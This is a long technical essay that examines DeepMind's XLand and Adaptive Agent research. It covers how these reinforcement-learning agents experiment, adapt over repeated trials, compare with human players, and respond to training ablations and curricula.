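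The team offers two explanations for the throwing. The agent might be looking for a ramp underneath the objects, or it might have a habit of moving objects around when it has no better strategy. Neither explanation involves a plan to build a ramp. The timing also counts against such a plan, since the value estimate rises after the agent has frozen the slab. If the agent had already recognised the slab as a way up, one might expect the estimate to rise before it used the gadget. This evidence is only suggestive, because the value estimate forecasts reward, and the agent could have a plan that the forecast does not reflect.

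DeepMind also published clips of agents reaching the same pyramid by other methods, so the success was not a single fluke. DeepMind wrote in its announcement that the agents' behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently. A habit of moving objects around would fit this description, provided that the agent can also recognise a useful result. To test whether the agent builds ramps on purpose, one could compare how often it freezes slabs that land in a useful position with how often it freezes slabs that land uselessly on the floor. Similar rates would suggest that the freezing was part of the same habit.

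### Moving three cubes until the goal is met

The third case looks most like learning. The agent is in a large open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. Its goal is to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple cube but not near each other. The solution is to put the cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle.

The agent begins by bringing all three cubes together. About ten seconds in, it looks at them when the black and yellow cubes are too close together, then moves them around. It keeps moving the cubes and looking at them for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds, it happens to find an arrangement that satisfies the goal. It looks at the cubes again and stops moving them, although the network's value estimate remains fairly low.

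Only one of the eight possible combinations of three true-or-false predicates satisfies this goal. Far fewer than one in eight physical arrangements produce that combination, so the puzzle is harder than it sounds.

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of alignment research, presented the work under a headline that described the agents as knowing how to experiment. The XLand team more cautiously suggests that the agent may experiment as a general fallback, playing with the objects when it cannot work out a solution and checking visually whether it has succeeded.

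An agent could do this without learning anything about the puzzle from failed arrangements. It would need to remember where cubes are when they are out of view and recognise when its goal was satisfied.

It is hard to tell from one episode whether an agent remembers its failures or picks at random. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten possible arrangements and only one is right. An agent that picks at random each time needs ten tries on average, while one that never repeats a failure needs 5.5, but either could succeed on the seventh try. The difference appears over many episodes. In those still unsolved after five tries, the random agent has a one in ten chance of success on its next try, while the agent that remembers has a one in five chance because only five arrangements are left.

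Real episodes would be harder to interpret. An agent that gathers the cubes into one place may find later attempts easier because the cubes are closer. An agent could also do better than random shuffling by using the displayed goal, which requires the black and yellow cubes to be apart. If it sees them together and moves one away, it is correcting a visible mistake, so even well-aimed corrections would not show that it had learned a rule during the episode.

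One part of the training could have produced both the shuffling and the stopping. The first two generations trained with "self reward-play", in which an agent earns reward for satisfying its goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again. The reward at each step is

$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

so it is positive only when the goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back. This encourages agents to keep changing their surroundings. Later generations started by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, and from the third generation on, agents earned ordinary reward for every step during which the goal was satisfied. Ordinary reward favours leaving a successful arrangement alone. A habit of disturbing objects could therefore have come from the early generations, and a habit of stopping at success from the later ones. This is a conjecture. To test it, one could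 train agents with and without self reward-play, match them for overall skill, and compare how often they reshuffle the cubes.

Forum readers disagreed about how impressive this habit is. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought the agent was often trying vaguely relevant things at random until something worked. The commenter considered planning in advance more impressive, and recognising a satisfied goal fairly easy by comparison. Another commenter was impressed by exactly this strategy, because the agent had to apply it to the right objects, use it only when it had no better idea, and stop at once when it worked. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because a fallback that works across thousands of unfamiliar games is a real achievement of training, even though the agent may learn nothing about the particular game it is playing.

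### The limits of one attempt per task

The most direct test of whether the agent learned the solution to the cube puzzle would be to return the cubes to their starting positions and let it try again with its memory intact, which the 2021 evaluation did not do. An agent that had learned the solution would line the cubes up immediately, while one that only shuffles and checks would take about as long as before.

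A single score also doesn't separate an agent's starting skill from its improvement during the episode. An agent that earns 450 might satisfy its goal halfway through and keep it satisfied, or it might satisfy it on and off for the whole two minutes. Even a clear rise in reward during the episode wouldn't establish that the agent had improved. Most XLand tasks involve walking to objects and moving them before any reward is possible, so an agent that doesn't adapt at all will usually earn more in the second minute than in the first.

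The three case studies are also limited because the team chose them to illustrate interesting behaviour. They show that the agent can switch options, use a fallen slab and shuffle cubes until it succeeds. They do not show how often it does these things, or in how many similar episodes it shuffled the cubes for two minutes and failed.

Other hand-written tasks suggest that the agent's experimentation is fairly narrow. One is a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, in which the co-player always goes for the yellow sphere. Holding the purple sphere would beat it. The fifth-generation agent steals the yellow sphere instead, which also earns reward, and never deliberately picks up the purple one. In another task, the agent has to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player follows the agent around, but the agent would have to discover this by watching how the co-player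 responds. The agent fails, and the team notes that it does not experiment with the co-player's behaviour. Since co-players are one of the few things an XLand agent has to learn about during an episode, this failure is evidence against a general ability to learn by experiment.

### Fine-tuning on hand-written tasks

The team also measured how quickly the agent learned when its weights could change. It trained the finished agent on each of several of the hand-written tasks for another 100 million steps, without population-based training or any adjustment of the training tasks. For comparison, it trained agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

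The team reported the results as a percentage of 900, the reward for satisfying the goal at every step. No agent can reach 900 on most tasks, because it has to get to the objects first, so the percentages understate how close each agent came to the best possible score.

| Agent | Average share of the 900-step maximum |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Finished agent, no further training | 39% |
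| Finished agent, 100 million further steps | 77% |

Agents trained from scratch earned no reward on most of these tasks, so the finished agent's earlier training was useful both for its first attempt and as a starting point for more training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* also reports that fine-tuning improved performance by 340% on average. Since the overall average only about doubled, the 340% is probably the mean of the percentage gains on each task, which gives great weight to tasks where the agent started close to zero. The selected tasks were also relatively hard for the agent, which averaged 65% of the maximum across the whole hand-written set.

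The extra training lasted a hundred million steps, which is about 111,000 episodes, or five months of continuous play. DeepMind describes this as quick adaptation because it took about 30 minutes in a simulator that runs much faster than real time. All of the improvement comes from changes to the weights rather than from memory within an episode.

In the task where the co-player follows the agent, the agent with fixed weights never got the co-player onto the target floor, but after fine-tuning it did so consistently. The network could therefore represent a successful policy, but the agent did not find one using its memory within a single episode. Fine-tuning had an advantage, because it had access to the reward and a very large number of attempts, while the agent had neither when it first played the task.

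## How the Adaptive Agent improves over repeated trials

Unlike the 2021 agents, the Adaptive Agent (AdA) gets several attempts at each new task. Each attempt starts from the same layout, and the agent keeps its memory between attempts. Its score rises over these attempts on most tasks, and the AdA team measured it in a way that leaves memory as the only plausible cause. What the agent remembers is harder to establish, because it could improve on a repeated layout by learning the rules of the game or just by learning where things are.

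### Rules that the agent has to discover

AdA plays in XLand 2.0, which keeps the worlds, players and movable objects of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* and adds production rules, which replace or remove objects when a condition holds. The condition can be that two things are within a metre of each other, that they touch, that a player holds an object, or that one thing has a clear line of sight to another. Goals use the same kinds of condition, but each goal is now a single condition with no alternatives.

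A program generates the single-player games, starting from the goal. It might pick the goal of holding a yellow pyramid, then add a chain of one to four rules that the player has to trigger in sequence to obtain the pyramid. The starting scene contains the ingredients for the first rule and up to ten distractors, objects that play no part in the chain. The program also adds dead ends, rules that use up objects and produce only distractors. Some dead ends destroy an object the player needs, so a player that triggers every rule it can may make the game unwinnable until the next trial. This can make the mistake worth remembering, just as ending the trial did for a wrong choice in the three-pair game.

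Finally, the program chooses at random what to hide from the player. It can hide a whole rule, so that the player knows only that the rule exists. It can replace an object with a numbered placeholder everywhere the object occurs in the rules. Or it can hide the relation, so that the player knows which objects matter but not, for example, whether they have to touch or only be near each other.

The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives an example of hidden objects, from an easier variant of "Wrong pair disappears". The goal is to hold a black cube, and the player sees these two rules:

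$$\text{touching}(?_1, ?_2) \to \text{black cube} \qquad\qquad \text{touching}(?_3, ?_2) \to \text{nothing}$$

The player can work out that one pair of objects makes the cube, that another pair vanishes, and that one object belongs to both pairs, but it has to find out which objects these are. In the harder variant, both rules are completely hidden, so the player also has to discover that touching two objects can make a cube.

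### What AdA sees and remembers

AdA receives a small colour image, its goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action and some information about the object in its hand. Unlike the 2021 agents, it also receives the reward from the previous step, a direct signal of when something has worked. Its inputs also include the time left in the trial and the number of trials remaining.

At each step, the network combines these inputs into one list of numbers and passes it to a Transformer-XL, a type of Transformer that stores results from earlier steps for later steps to use. AdA's Transformer-XL has six layers, each storing results from the last 300 steps. Since those results contain information from further back, the agent can in principle draw on 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. This covers the longest training episode, which has six trials of 300 steps each.

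The training algorithm, Muesli, has the network predict the reward, the future return and its own action probabilities for the current step and each of the next four. Muesli corrects the reward and return predictions using what actually happened, and shifts the policy toward actions with a higher estimated return than average. No part of this design is dedicated to working out hidden rules or keeping a list of failed attempts. If AdA does either, it acquired the ability during its 100 billion steps of training on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

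### Scoring the last trial

The team tested AdA in separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials. Only the last trial of each episode counted towards the score:

$$S_m(k) = \frac{R_m(k)}{N_m}$$

Here $R_m(k)$ is the total reward in the last of $k$ trials on task $m$, averaged over 50 runs. AdA earns reward on every step that its goal is satisfied, so the maximum reward depends on how quickly the goal can be reached, which varies by task. The normaliser $N_m$ adjusts for this. To calculate it, the team fine-tuned an earlier copy of AdA on the test tasks until it stopped improving, then took its best last-trial reward on each task across all trial counts up to 13. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as this fine-tuned copy, which may still fall short of perfect play.

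Comparing whole trials avoids a problem with the 2021 results, where reward could rise within an attempt even if the agent learned nothing. AdA's trials on a given task all have the same length and starting layout, so this effect is equally strong in each.

The method also controls for the trial counter, which shows the agent how many trials remain and could change its behavior in the last one even if it had learned nothing. The counter reads zero in the last trial of every episode, whether the episode had one trial or thirteen, so only the agent's memory of earlier trials differs. A fixed policy would therefore have the same average score for every $k$.

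### Results on 1,000 new tasks

AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the single-player test tasks when given one trial and on 72% when given 13. Its 20th-percentile score across these tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks, with particularly strong gains from one trial to two.

AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials, but its scores kept rising up to 13 trials and did not improve further after that. Its ability to use earlier trials therefore extends somewhat beyond the episode lengths it trained on.

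If the team read the 80% figure off the gap between the curves in its chart, the figure describes the distribution of scores and does not count individual tasks. The chart shows the score at each percentile, so it ranks the tasks separately for each number of trials. Suppose five tasks have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the worst one rises to 1 while the others stay the same. The ranked scores become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the score at every rank rises by 0.2 even though only one task has improved. However, at least 320 of the 1,000 tasks must have improved, because the share scoring above 0.8 rose from 40% to 72%.

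### A twin trained on single attempts

A score can also rise because the early attempts were unusually poor. An agent trained on several trials might give up some reward in the first one to explore, then seem to learn a great deal when it tries to score well.

To check whether AdA improves over later trials only because its first attempt is weak, the team trained a second agent in the same way, but with only one trial per episode. That agent was therefore trained only to do well on its first attempt. AdA matched it on a single trial of the test tasks, so AdA's later gains start from an equally good first attempt.

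AdA scored almost the same in the first trial of an eight-trial episode as when it had only one trial. It could see how many trials remained, but this did not lead it to give up any reward in the first trial in order to explore.

The team suggests that this may be the best policy for XLand 2.0 or may reveal a limitation of the training. One possible cause is the discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward count for 1% less with each step of delay. With 20-second trials (150 steps), a reward one trial later counts for about 22% as much as an immediate one. With the longest trials, it counts for about 5% as much.

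A discount this steep can change which policy is best. The earlier game had three pairs of objects and a button that always gives a reward of 1/2. Without a discount, three trials were enough to make trying the pairs worthwhile. With 20-second trials and AdA's discount, trying the pairs is worth 0.53 and pressing the button is worth 0.64, and the button remains the better choice for any number of trials. AdA's training thus favours exploration that gives up little reward or soon leads to more.

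The comparison with the twin covers only a single trial, so it does not show whether the twin would also improve over several. The twin has a memory too, which it needs to remember where things are within a trial. If it kept that memory across trials, it might improve simply by returning to objects it had already found. Testing the twin on two or more trials would show how much of AdA's gain depends on having trained with repeated trials, and how much any agent with a good memory would achieve.

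### Two players

The team also trained a separate, larger agent on an equal mixture of single-player and two-player games. In the two-player games, both players had the same goal, and the agent's partner was either an earlier version of itself or a player that moved at random. The agent adapted on almost 90% of new two-player tasks when tested with a copy of itself as its partner.

In these games, the agents also have to work out who does what. In the probe task "Pass over the wall repeatedly", an opaque wall separates the two players, and some of the objects cannot move. The players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. The pair solves the task more efficiently with more trials.

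The team tested whether the copies were dividing the work on 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies of the agent did much better than one copy with a partner that moved at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divide the work, but a random partner can also do damage, for instance by knocking the wrong objects together and triggering a dead end, so a partner that stood still would be a fairer baseline.

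Improvement is also harder to attribute to one agent when two play together. If one player learns and the other has a fixed policy, both will score higher in later trials because they share the goal. Researchers could test whether each copy adapts by clearing one copy's memory between trials and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### The comparison with human players

DeepMind recruited 100 people through an internal crowdsourcing pool to play its 30 hand-written single-player probe tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty to learn the controls and how XLand works.

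A person's memory can't be cleared between episodes, so each person played each probe task in only one episode, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Everyone played the tasks in a different order, with similar tasks kept apart, to even out the effect of learning from earlier tasks. Technical problems prevented 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes from finishing, which left an average of about 19 people for each combination of task and number of trials.

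The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with the number of trials. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human players' scores, especially over the first few trials. AdA could solve "Small workstation, all rules visible", which requires careful handling of many objects on a high plateau, while the human players could not. The human players could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using an object as a tool.

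People saw a much sharper image than the agent did and had unlimited time before each trial to read the goal and any visible rules. But they played over a network connection, and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

The team therefore presented the results in two ways. One used the standard normaliser, based on the fine-tuned copy of AdA. The other divided the human and AdA curves each by its own maximum, and the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also subtracts each curve's minimum. On this second scale, AdA's curve lies above the human one, which supports a claim about the pace of improvement, but the rescaling removes any difference in skill. For example, a player who improves from 0.2 to 0.4 and another who improves from 0.3 to 0.6 end up with identical curves.

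"Human timescale" therefore means that AdA and practised human players improve over a similar number of trials on these 30 tasks. Eight trials take at most five minutes and 20 seconds of play. The phrase does not cover earlier training or practice. If each of AdA's 100 billion training steps is one observation, at 7.5 observations per second, its training amounts to about 420 years of play. The human players had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of handling real objects.

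The comparison also gives AdA a small advantage. AdA never trained on the probe tasks, but the team used the median score on those tasks to choose hyperparameters for its best agent, so the tasks had some influence on which version of AdA was compared with the human players.

AdA and the human players may have learned different things even though their learning curves were similar. Both returned to the same layout in every trial, so both could improve by remembering where the objects were.

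### "Wrong pair disappears", trial by trial

One episode of "Wrong pair disappears", with both rules completely hidden, shows how these gains can happen. The world has drops that the agent can go down but not back up, and the agent can see only a small part of the layout at once.

In the first trial, AdA brings the wrong objects together and reaches a dead end, with a score of 0. After 20 seconds, the world resets. In the second trial, AdA finds the right combination, makes the cube and scores 13. In the third, it makes the cube again by a more efficient route and scores 16. (These scores are not on the normalised scale, where 1 is roughly the maximum.) Averaged over many episodes, AdA's last-trial reward also rises with the number of trials, and with eight trials it comes close to that of the fine-tuned agent.

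The team describes the early trials as "structured hypothesis-driven exploration". AdA gets one pair wrong and then tries another, which fits that description but also fits random choice. An agent choosing at random between only two pairs would follow a failure with a success half the time. DeepMind cautions on the project site for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that its recorded episodes show common patterns and that AdA does not behave the same way in every episode. The rise in the average over many runs is therefore better evidence that memory matters than any single recovery from a mistake.

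The episode also suggests that AdA's improvement has more than one source. AdA had already found a pair of objects that worked and made the cube once by the end of the second trial, so the last three points probably came from reaching the objects sooner or handling them better. The team likewise interprets the rising average as a sign that AdA solves the task more consistently and more quickly.

### Learning the rules or learning the layout

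Only the agent's starting direction varies from trial to trial. AdA cannot just repeat its earlier sequence of actions, because the same steps would take it somewhere else. But once it has looked around and worked out which way it is facing, it can follow a route it remembers.

Suppose a trial lasts 150 steps, and the agent earns one point of reward for each step left after it brings the right objects together. In the first trial, it spends 60 steps searching for objects, 40 testing pairs and 30 carrying the right objects together, so it earns 20 points. If it remembers only where the objects are, the search might take 10 steps in the next trial, raising its reward to 70. If it remembers only which pair works, it can skip the testing, raising its reward to 60. Either kind of memory at least triples the reward, and practice in handling the objects could add more.

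The main result, an improvement on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks, does not separate these effects. The program that generated the tasks chose at random which parts of the rules to hide, and the team reports scores for all the tasks together. The result therefore covers games where AdA had rules to discover and games where it could read some or all of them from the start. The terrain was also new to AdA, so it could learn something about the layout in any of the tasks.

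The probe tasks offer a better chance to tell the effects apart, because some come in pairs that differ only in whether the rules are visible. Others have no production rules.

| Probe tasks | What AdA could learn from one trial to the next |
|---|---|
| "Irreversible production" and "Small workstation", rules hidden | Rules, layout and handling |
| The same two tasks, all rules visible | Layout and handling |
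| Three navigation and two object-permanence tasks, no production rules | Layout and routes |
| "Don't act", rules hidden | That touching or lifting an object destroys it |

These pairs could be used to measure how much of the missing information AdA recovers by playing. In an invented example, AdA scores 0.7 on its first attempt when the rules are visible and 0.2 when they are hidden, so knowing the rules raises its score by 0.5. If the scores after eight trials are 0.9 and 0.8, the gap has shrunk to 0.1, and AdA has made up for most of its ignorance of the rules. The appendices do not contain this calculation. They chart AdA's reward on each probe task separately, without combining the tasks by whether their rules are hidden.

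Even this measure would be approximate. Knowing the objects' locations probably saves more time when the rules are hidden, because the agent has to fetch more objects to test the rules, so some of the narrowing would come from learning the layout. Also, only two pairs of tasks have the rules completely hidden in one version and completely visible in the other, which is too few to support a conclusion about XLand 2.0 as a whole.

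"3 spheres jumbled" has nearly the same structure as the three-pair game. Only one of the three spheres creates the object the agent needs when picked up, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. An agent that remembers its failures would again succeed by the third trial at the latest. But the spheres return to the same places each trial, so the agent could succeed by remembering locations, without learning which kind of sphere works.

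"Don't act" comes closer to testing only whether the agent can learn a hidden rule. The agent earns reward from the beginning and loses it for the rest of the trial if it touches or lifts one of the two objects. It doesn't have to learn a route or refine a movement, so if it disturbed an object in the first trial and left both alone in the next, it would probably have learned what happens when it touches them. However, an agent that stands still whenever it is receiving reward would do well from the start without needing to learn the rule.

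The four "Same signature" tasks look identical at the start, so AdA cannot identify the right solution from the layout. One needs matching colours, another needs three rules in turn, a third has two dead ends, and in the fourth the agent has to destroy a black sphere before it makes the yellow cube, or both vanish. If AdA reliably went straight to the right solution in later trials of all four, that would be strong evidence that it remembers what its actions did. It would still not show whether AdA had learned a rule it could apply elsewhere or a procedure that works only in this room.

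AdA sometimes fails to learn a simple fact about the layout. In the task "Object permanence: yellow cube", it can see the yellow cube from its starting point but loses sight of it before it has to choose between two paths. The right-hand path leads to the cube, but DeepMind reports on the project site that AdA tends to explore only the left-hand path for several trials, earning no reward. The team suspects that training gave it a preference for going left or for black cubes, since there is a black cube on that side. A single demonstration of the correct route overcomes this habit, but AdA's own failures often don't.

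Moving the objects between trials while keeping the rules the same would be a more direct test, since an agent that had only memorised a route would return to the objects' old positions.

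## Which parts of training produce the adaptation

AdA trained with repeated trials, a long memory, a large pool of tasks, an automated curriculum and a teacher. The AdA team measured what each part contributes with ablations, in which they retrained the agent with one part removed or changed. Nearly every part raised AdA's scores. It is harder to tell which parts help AdA learn from earlier trials, because an agent that moves or sees better will score higher in every trial, including the first. A part that specifically supports adaptation should raise scores more in later trials than in the first.

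### The set-up of the comparisons

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* keeps the other settings the same within each comparison, with one exception, but changes them between comparisons. The team therefore warns against comparing scores across experiments.

| What varied | Total parameters | Task pool | Curriculum | Teacher | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | 76M | 25B | No-op filter | None | 50B |
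| Memory length | 76M | 200M | No-op filter | Yes | 25B |
| Number of trials | 76M | 200M | No-op filter | Yes | 50B |
| Model size | 41M to 533M | 25B | No-op filter | Yes | 75B |
| Size of task pool | 76M and 175M | 200M or 25B | No-op filter | Yes | 25B |
| Complexity of worlds | 41M to 175M | 200M or 250M | No-op filter | Different for each pool | 23B |
| Distillation | 76M and 533M | One- and two-player tasks | Prioritised level replay | With and without | 22B |

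The main single-player agent has 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps with prioritised level replay, so most of the ablations test a smaller agent with a simpler curriculum.

The team also trained only one network per condition, which it justified by training five copies of the 76-million-parameter agent from different starting weights. At any number of trials, the standard deviation across the five was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. Large differences in the ablations are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the check covers only one configuration, and a weakened agent may vary more. Lange and Sprekeler found that identical training could produce either an agent that learns or one with a fixed policy when the two strategies were nearly equally good.

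### What kind of memory the agent needs

The team compared three types of memory in networks of the same total size. The first was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that stores everything it remembers in a single hidden state. The second was a GRU that could also look back at 64 stored copies of its earlier activations, saved every eighth step to cover about 500 steps. The third was AdA's usual Transformer-XL.

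The Transformer-XL performed best, and the GRU with stored activations did almost as well. The team concludes that the plain GRU could not adapt in XLand 2.0. All three networks trained on the same pool of tasks with the same kind of reward, so a broad set of tasks is not enough by itself to make an agent learn across trials.

Recurrent networks can still learn in context. Those that Mikulik and colleagues trained came close to optimal play in tasks of 20 steps. But an AdA episode can last 1,800 steps, each with a new image, and a plain recurrent network has to carry a useful fact from the first trial through every later update of its hidden state. A network with stored activations can retrieve the fact when needed. The 2021 agents also used a recurrent network without such a store, so they might have struggled to adapt across trials even if their training had included multiple trials.

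The team then varied the length of the Transformer-XL's memory, storing between 100 and 700 steps in each of its six layers. Longer memories gave higher scores, especially on the tasks where the agent did worst. Surprisingly, scores on five-trial episodes, which last at most 1,500 steps, kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps.

This is probably because a layer can directly access only its own stored steps. With 300 stored steps, each layer can look back by the length of the longest trial. Older information is available only if more recent activations carry it, and the network has to learn to preserve it. The team likewise concludes that the Transformer-XL uses stored activations more easily than information passed on indirectly.

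The team reports that longer memory and larger models both help more when the agent has more trials. This is expected if both support adaptation, but the team's plots exaggerate the pattern. They show a score $y$ as $-\log(1-y)$, which stretches the top of the scale, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 looks about five times as large as a rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Since scores are higher after 13 trials than after one, the same gain in score produces a steeper line for 13 trials. The steeper lines show that the shortfall from 1 shrinks by a larger proportion, but not necessarily that the score itself rises by more.

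### Training on up to 24 trials

Agents that trained on one to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. The team tried two ways to extend this improvement, raising the maximum number of training trials to 24 and giving the agent a memory four times as long.

The team put a GRU in front of the Transformer-XL to lengthen the memory without extra computation. The GRU summarises recent history at every step, and the Transformer-XL stores only every fourth summary. This increases the theoretical memory length from 1,800 to 7,200 steps, exactly enough for 24 trials of the maximum length. Adding the GRU without lengthening the memory made little difference.

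Training on more trials had the largest effect. It raised scores in later trials even with the original memory, and more so with the longer one. The longer memory gave no benefit to agents that had trained on at most six trials. Agents with both the longer memory and training on more trials continued to adapt in episodes longer than 30 minutes.

This is the clearest evidence in the ablations that practice with repeated trials matters, because the gains appear in the later trials. The team also concludes that AdA draws on knowledge from many trials rather than following a simple rule based only on the previous one. A longer memory helped even though the original could already reach back through at least six trials, which supports this conclusion.

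Longer training episodes could help by making early exploration more worthwhile, as in the bandits of Lange and Sprekeler. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, because AdA discounts later rewards steeply. With 20-second trials, a reward five trials later is worth only about 0.05% as much as an immediate one. More likely, longer episodes help by giving the agent practice. An agent that trains on 24 trials spends much of its time with a long record of the task in memory, and gradient descent can adjust the weights to use that record.

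The agent's inputs may also explain part of the difference. AdA sees a flag that is on when more than five trials remain. In the original six-trial training episodes, at most five trials remain once the first begins, so the flag is never on. In a 24-trial test episode, it is on for the first 18 trials. Agents trained on longer episodes had the advantage of having seen the flag on during training. Hiding the flag and the timing information from both kinds of agent would test this explanation.

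None of these experiments compares training on several trials with training on one, which would require testing AdA's single-attempt twin over several trials.

### Model size and teachers

The team compared seven network sizes, from 41 million to 533 million total parameters. It varied only the Transformer's width and kept six layers, because extra layers would also have extended the memory. Larger networks scored higher after the same number of training steps, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

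Larger networks also need more computation per step. When the team gave every size the same total computation, the smallest network trained for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a network with 141 million parameters did best. The team suspects that its software ran large networks inefficiently when they chose actions. When it counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks still did better, but by a smaller margin. The best size for AdA therefore depends on how much computation is available for training.

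The largest network did not benefit much from its size without distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to match the action probabilities of one that has already been trained (the teacher). For the first 4 billion steps, the student chooses its own actions and learns from both reward and the probabilities the teacher assigns to each action given the same history. After that, it trains with reinforcement learning alone.

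The 533-million-parameter network did much worse than the 76-million-parameter one when trained without a teacher, but clearly better when the smaller network taught it. The team also trained a 76-million-parameter network for 25 billion steps and used it to teach an identical new network. The student overtook its teacher, even with the teacher's training steps added to the student's total. A third generation improved again, but by less.

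The team suggests that early training leaves a network with poor internal representations that are hard to remove later. A student network trained from scratch may avoid this problem because it imitates a competent policy from the start.

DeepMind had already used this method, which it calls generational training, for the 2021 agents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* compares the fifth generation with a fourth generation that continued training. The fifth did better, even after the fourth had received the same amount of training.

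Distillation could pass on a teacher's ability to adapt, because the student learns to match the teacher's action probabilities at every point in a multi-trial episode, including after failures. But adaptation can't originate in distillation, since AdA's teacher learned by reinforcement learning from scratch and the Transformer-XL in the memory comparison adapted without a teacher. Distillation seems to make it possible to train a large network, which then adapts better than a small one.

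### More tasks and more complicated worlds

The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. Each task combines a world with a game. The smaller pool pairs 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one pairs 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The larger pool therefore has at most 500,000 different sets of goals and rules.

Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, particularly at the 20th percentile. The difference was greater for the 175-million-parameter network than for the 76-million-parameter one. The team takes this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool, meaning they learn details of the training tasks that don't carry over to new ones.

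A pool of 200 million tasks could be too small even though a rough calculation suggests that the agent never encounters most of them. With this curriculum, the agent plays each accepted task for 30 episodes. If trial lengths and trial counts are spread evenly over their ranges, that takes about 20,000 steps per task, so 25 billion steps cover about 1.25 million tasks, less than 1% of even the smaller pool.

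Individual games and worlds recur much more often than whole tasks:

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate tasks played | 1.25 million | 1.25 million |
| Average number of tasks per game | 25 | 2.5 |
| Average number of tasks per world | 310 | 25 |

The curriculum favours some tasks over others, so the most useful games and worlds probably recur even more. An agent trained on the smaller pool has more chances to memorise features of a particular game or world than one trained on the larger pool. The larger pool has both more games and more worlds, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. New worlds give the agent practice in finding its way around, and new games give it practice in working out rules. Both agents also began by imitating the same teacher, which had trained on the smaller pool.

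The team reports that the larger pool raised scores, but does not claim that the benefit grows with the number of trials. The result is therefore good evidence that more variety helps AdA generalise, but weaker evidence that more variety turns a fixed policy into a learner. The experiment compared only two pool sizes, so it also cannot show whether there is a threshold in pool size. Smaller experiments with many pool sizes can test for one more directly.

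To test complexity separately, the team replaced the varied terrain with a single empty room but kept the same goals, production rules and objects. They used 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects to keep the number of tasks similar. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the network grew beyond 112 million parameters, whereas with varied terrain it kept rising up to 175 million, the largest size tested.

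The team interprets this as evidence that a simple environment limits the benefit of larger networks, but the two groups of agents had different teachers. The empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations that began with agents trained in the original XLand. The teacher for the varied worlds had trained from scratch in XLand 2.0. The team acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of the teacher. It also gave the two groups different tests, each drawn from the kind of world that group had trained in.

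### How the 2021 agents got their training tasks

A large pool of tasks is of little use if the agent can't learn from most of them. Reinforcement learning has no successful action to make more likely if the agent never earns any reward on a task, and nothing left to improve if the agent already does as well as possible. An automated curriculum is designed to select tasks between these extremes and to change its selection as the agent improves.

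DeepMind trained the 2021 agents with dynamic task generation. This procedure creates a candidate task, then runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that chooses actions at random. The agent trains on the task only if the results pass three tests. $R$ is the agent's total reward in an episode, and $R_c$ is the control policy's.

- The task is not too easy: $\Pr[R > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$. The agent must rarely score above a high threshold.
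- The task is not too hard: $\Pr[R > R_c + m_>] > m_{>\text{cont}}$. The agent must beat the control policy by a set margin often enough.
- Skill makes a difference: $\mathbb{E}[R_c] < m_{\text{cont}}$. Random actions must not earn much on average.

Suppose that the curriculum keeps a task only if the agent beats the control policy by more than 2 in all ten episodes, the agent never scores above 450 out of 900, and the control policy averages below 5. The agent would then train on a task that it solves slowly, reliably earning about 100, but not on one where it earns 300 half the time and nothing otherwise. Lowering $m_{>\text{cont}}$ would admit the second task. The thresholds therefore affect what kind of improvement the agent practises, and DeepMind let them change during training.

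The accepted tasks became harder without a fixed schedule. Later agents faced stronger co-players, more competitive games, and goals that could be met in fewer ways.

Removing dynamic task generation cut performance by about 65% in an experiment similar to the third generation's training. In a separate test of early training, agents trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Without dynamic task generation or the self reward-play that encouraged exploration, agents learned no meaningful policy.

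These agents had one trial per task, so these figures don't measure improvement between trials. They show that an agent needs the right training tasks to become competent in XLand at all, and it must be competent before it can learn much from experimenting there.

### AdA's two curricula

AdA's simpler curriculum, no-op filtering, adapts the 2021 method and uses a control policy that does nothing. The agent and the control policy each play ten test episodes, as before, and each episode has one trial. Most thresholds are fractions of the trial's length because AdA's trials vary in duration.

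The agent may score above 40% of the trial's length in at most five of its ten episodes. Its best and worst scores must differ by at least 1% of the trial's length. It must also score noticeably above the control policy's best score at least once, or noticeably below the control policy's worst score at least three times. The second option lets in games where acting does harm, such as those that reward the player from the start unless it disturbs something. Another test caps the control policy's score at 110% of the trial's length, so it apparently never excludes anything.

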